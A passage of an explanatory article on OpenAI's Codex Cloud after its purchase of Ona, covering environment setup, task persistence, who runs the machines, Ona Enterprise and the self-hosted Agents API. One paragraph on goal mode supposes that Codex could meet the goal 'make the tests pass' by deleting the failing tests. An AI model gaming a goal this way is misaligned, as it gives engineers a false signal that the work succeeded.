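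At launch, OpenAI didn't charge separately for standard cloud machines, so users paid only for the model. But machines are usually the cheap part of a long task, and usage limits matter more to someone who leaves an agent working overnight. On plans with an allowance or credits, an agent that reaches the limit mid-turn can finish that turn, within fair-use limits, but may then have to wait for more credits or a reset. For companies that pay by the token (a small unit of text that models process), whether the agent can keep working depends on the budgets their administrators have set.

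### From setup to pull request

In the earlier Codex cloud, people wrote a setup script and hoped it covered everything the agent would need. Codex now does much of that preparation itself and asks a person to approve the result. CodeReport Global describes most of the process:

1. An engineer creates an environment on the web or in the desktop app and chooses the GitHub repositories it needs.
2. Codex inspects the project to find out which languages, package versions, tools and services it uses. It then installs them and tests the setup.
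3. The engineer supplies anything Codex couldn't get, such as access to a private package store, and can ask for particular versions or commands.
4. The engineer reads Codex's report on the setup, checks the files, resolves any unfinished work, and publishes the environment.
5. Someone starts a task and chooses to run it in the cloud. The task gets its own workspace, which starts from the published environment.
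6. Codex works on the task, and the engineer can follow its progress and give new instructions.
7. The engineer reviews the changed files and the test results, then commits the changes or opens a pull request.

Testing the setup in advance is an improvement for long tasks. If Java 25 doesn't install properly, the engineer finds out before publishing the environment, instead of the next morning, after the agent has been stuck for ten hours. But the test can't find every problem. Codex may not discover that it needs the fraud-checking service until it runs a payment from start to finish.

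People can start and continue tasks from a phone, a browser or the desktop app. The task stays on OpenAI's machine, and each device shows the same work. An engineer could start the Java upgrade at a desk, tell Codex from a train to leave the logging library alone, and read the test results in a browser at home. However, people can prepare the environment only on desktop or web.

If a task began on the engineer's own computer, the engineer can check it from a phone only while that computer is on and reachable, so it's important to choose the cloud before leaving the office. One user who replied to VeitB asked OpenAI to connect the command-line and cloud versions so that people wouldn't have to move work between them.

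### Does the machine persist?

Only the published environment, a saved starting point, lasts between Codex tasks. Each new task starts from it in a separate workspace. The Tailscale setup supports this, because OpenAI requires a reusable key so that "new cloud task VMs join your network", which would make little sense if one machine stayed with a project for weeks.

Test data that Codex generates in one task therefore won't be there in the next unless someone has saved it to GitHub or added it to the published environment. CodeReport Global warns that a published setup does not replace source control.

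It is less clear whether a single task keeps the same machine throughout. OpenAI says people can continue a cloud task from another device, so the conversation must survive, and presumably the agent's edits do too. But OpenAI doesn't say on its help page how long it keeps a machine that is waiting for an answer. After a night's wait, Codex may continue on the same machine or on a replacement. As with Claude Code, it's safest to have the agent push its work to GitHub before a long wait.

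OpenAI can keep files for longer, as it does in ChatGPT Work, the product for reports and other office tasks that it announced on 9 July. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) reports that by the end of August the cloud version had a persistent file system shared between sessions. OpenAI also launched Dots at DevDay, which are always-on personal agents, each with its own cloud computer. 凤凰网 reports that Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots all use the same harness, so the harness doesn't seem to determine how long the files last.

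A fresh machine is probably better for code because it avoids the drift and leftover malware that a long-lived one can collect. Persistent computers can also be confusing. In Shipper's tests of a Dot, both Shipper and the agent lost track of whether the agent should work on its own computer, in the app's browser or in another thread. Still, someone who read "persistent environments" in June might have expected a machine that keeps everything, and Codex Cloud offers something narrower.

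### Whose machines are they?

According to OpenAI's help page, Codex Cloud runs on "OpenAI-managed computers", and the page lists no setting for running cloud tasks anywhere else. The bank that couldn't put its payments code on OpenAI's machines in June therefore has the same problem with the new service. Connecting those machines to the bank's network through Tailscale doesn't solve that problem.

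At DevDay OpenAI also announced Private Intelligence, which 凤凰网 describes as a way to carry out safety checks without storing customers' content. That could reassure a bank about what OpenAI keeps, but it wouldn't help one whose rules forbid running its code on a supplier's machine.

### Codex through Ona after the deal

The bank can instead run Codex through Ona, which is still a separate product with its own dashboard. Starting a new Codex session there requires Ona's Enterprise plan and a runner on AWS or Google Cloud.

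In early July it was the other way round, with official support only on Ona Cloud. The change fits OpenAI's stated interest in big organisations but leaves small customers worse off.

Customers on the lower-priced Core plan can still open their existing environments and other resources, as far as their permissions allow, but they can't start new Codex sessions or agent runs from the dashboard. Ona says it hasn't changed what each plan may do through its API and command-line tool, so some Core customers may still be able to start them that way. Ona's Codex guide lists only AWS and Google Cloud runners. It doesn't mention Ona Cloud, which runs on machines that Ona manages, so it's unclear whether that option is still supported. A small firm that relied on Ona Cloud should ask Ona before planning any work there.

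An Enterprise customer also pays for the model through the key connected to its runner. A bank with a ChatGPT Enterprise plan probably can't use that plan's allowance for Codex on Ona, so it would get a separate bill for that usage.

Codex on Ona has a goal mode for long tasks, in which it keeps working until it achieves the goal instead of ending its turn before the work is finished. Goal mode is on by default. If an administrator turns it off, members can still use Codex, but Ona rejects goal mode requests.

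The wording of the goal matters. If the goal is "Make the tests pass", Codex could achieve it by deleting the tests that fail. "Make the full test suite pass on Java 25 without changing any test" prevents this, and the bank can check it. Codex might also spend all weekend on a goal it can't reach, for example if the payments service depends on a library that will never work with Java 25. Ona lets customers set a time limit on its Automations, but its description of goal mode doesn't include one.

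Ona's persistent machines are also at a small disadvantage in getting new Codex models, which need a recent version of the agent software. Ona doesn't update that software in existing environments, so an engineer who keeps one environment for weeks may not be able to use a model that a colleague gets in a new one. Even in a new environment, Codex uses GPT-5.6 Sol unless someone chooses a GPT-6 model from the menu.

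### The Agents API

OpenAI has another way to run agents on a customer's machines, the Agents API, which it released as a public beta in September (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Agents API* describes it as a way to "build durable cloud agents with a managed Codex harness". It is for developers who want to put agents into their own software, and either OpenAI or the customer can supply the machine.

OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains the customer-run version. For the bank, it would work like this:

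1. The bank's own application asks OpenAI for a new session and specifies that the bank will supply the environment. OpenAI returns an identifier and a web address.
2. The application starts a machine in the bank's cloud and gives it those two things, along with a restricted key.
3. The machine runs a program called the executor, which opens a connection out to OpenAI. The bank's firewall has to allow only two of OpenAI's addresses and no incoming connections.
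4. The application sends the request, for example to upgrade the payments service.
5. The harness, which runs at OpenAI, asks the model what to do and sends the resulting command to the executor. The executor runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the turn is over.

If the connection drops, the executor reconnects. If the machine itself fails, the bank's software has to deal with it.

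The machine can be almost anything, including a laptop. OpenAI has setup guides for ten suppliers, among them AWS, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B and Oracle. Ona isn't one of them, which is odd because OpenAI bought it to run agents on customers' machines. Perhaps OpenAI wants to keep Ona for customers who buy a finished product.

This arrangement very closely matches the part of the June announcement in which the customer controls the machine while OpenAI provides the model and coordinates the work. But OpenAI also described something people could hand work to and check on from anywhere, which the API doesn't include. The bank would have to write an application that starts sessions, tracks their progress, shows engineers the results and shuts down the machines. Each session also needs its own executor.

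The bank would also have to build some of the security. Codex Cloud has built-in network secrets, but for a customer's own machine, OpenAI recommends a similar proxy that the customer has to set up.

The Agents API gives a company with good engineers the parts to build a service like the one OpenAI promised for Codex, but it shouldn't count as that service. Coder, an Ona competitor, wanted Codex's background agents to run on any infrastructure. The API provides only some of what Coder asked for, because an engineer still can't open Codex and send a task to a Coder machine.

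At DevDay OpenAI and AWS also launched Bedrock Managed Agents, which 凤凰网 lists together with the Agents API and not with Codex.

### The June promises against the record

| June promise | In Codex Cloud | Date | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work after a laptop closes | Available | May 2025, in the earlier Codex cloud | Available in Ona |
| Persistent environments | Partial: the setup lasts, but each task gets a new machine | 30 September 2026 | Ona keeps a stopped machine's disk |
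| Execution in the customer's own cloud | Not found | December 2026 | Ona Enterprise, by autumn 2026; Agents API, in beta since September 2026 |
| Scoped access | Partial: protected keys work for web services but not for most databases | October 2026 | Customers build this themselves with the Agents API |
| Logging | Partial: OpenAI records usage, but a full trace needs other logs | December 2026 | Ona logs the commands its Automations run |
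| Review | Available | April 2026 at the latest | Ona can open pull requests |

Codex could already do both things marked "available" before OpenAI announced the deal. OpenAI needed Ona least for letting Codex work without the user's computer running, the promise that Tech Times' *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Run Codex Coding Agents for Hours* (2026) put in its headline.

OpenAI's Compliance API gives companies logs of Codex use, both in the cloud and on people's own machines. But OpenAI describes these logs as separate from the parts of the API that deal specifically with cloud tasks, so an auditor may have to collect data from both. Neither would show which database account deleted a record.

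OpenAI has also made progress on fixing vulnerabilities, one of the examples it gave in June. Codex Security Cloud, also launched at DevDay, continuously scans repositories for security flaws and prepares tested fixes, according to 凤凰网.

The most important gap is execution in the customer's own cloud, because that promise gave OpenAI its best reason to buy Ona. Companies can run tasks there, but only outside the service that OpenAI now calls Codex Cloud. An engineer at the bank can't yet use Codex on a phone to start a task on the bank's own AWS machines.

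### Which of this came from Ona?

Codex Cloud appeared seven weeks after the deal closed. Ona's team had joined the Codex team by then and may well have helped build it, but neither the forum announcement nor OpenAI's help page mentions Ona.

The design resembles Ona's, since both prepare an environment in advance and then start a separate machine for each task. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI used Ona's technology, because Cursor's arrangement with E2B also gives each task its own sandbox. OpenAI could also build cloud services for agents without Ona. It had run the earlier Codex cloud since 2025 and announced ChatGPT Work a month before the deal closed.

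Seven weeks is also a short time to design, test and release a service of this size, even with agents writing much of the code, so OpenAI had probably begun the work before Ona's staff arrived. Ona's own Enterprise product is the only route to Codex that clearly runs on Ona's technology, and the bank still has to buy it from Ona's sales team.
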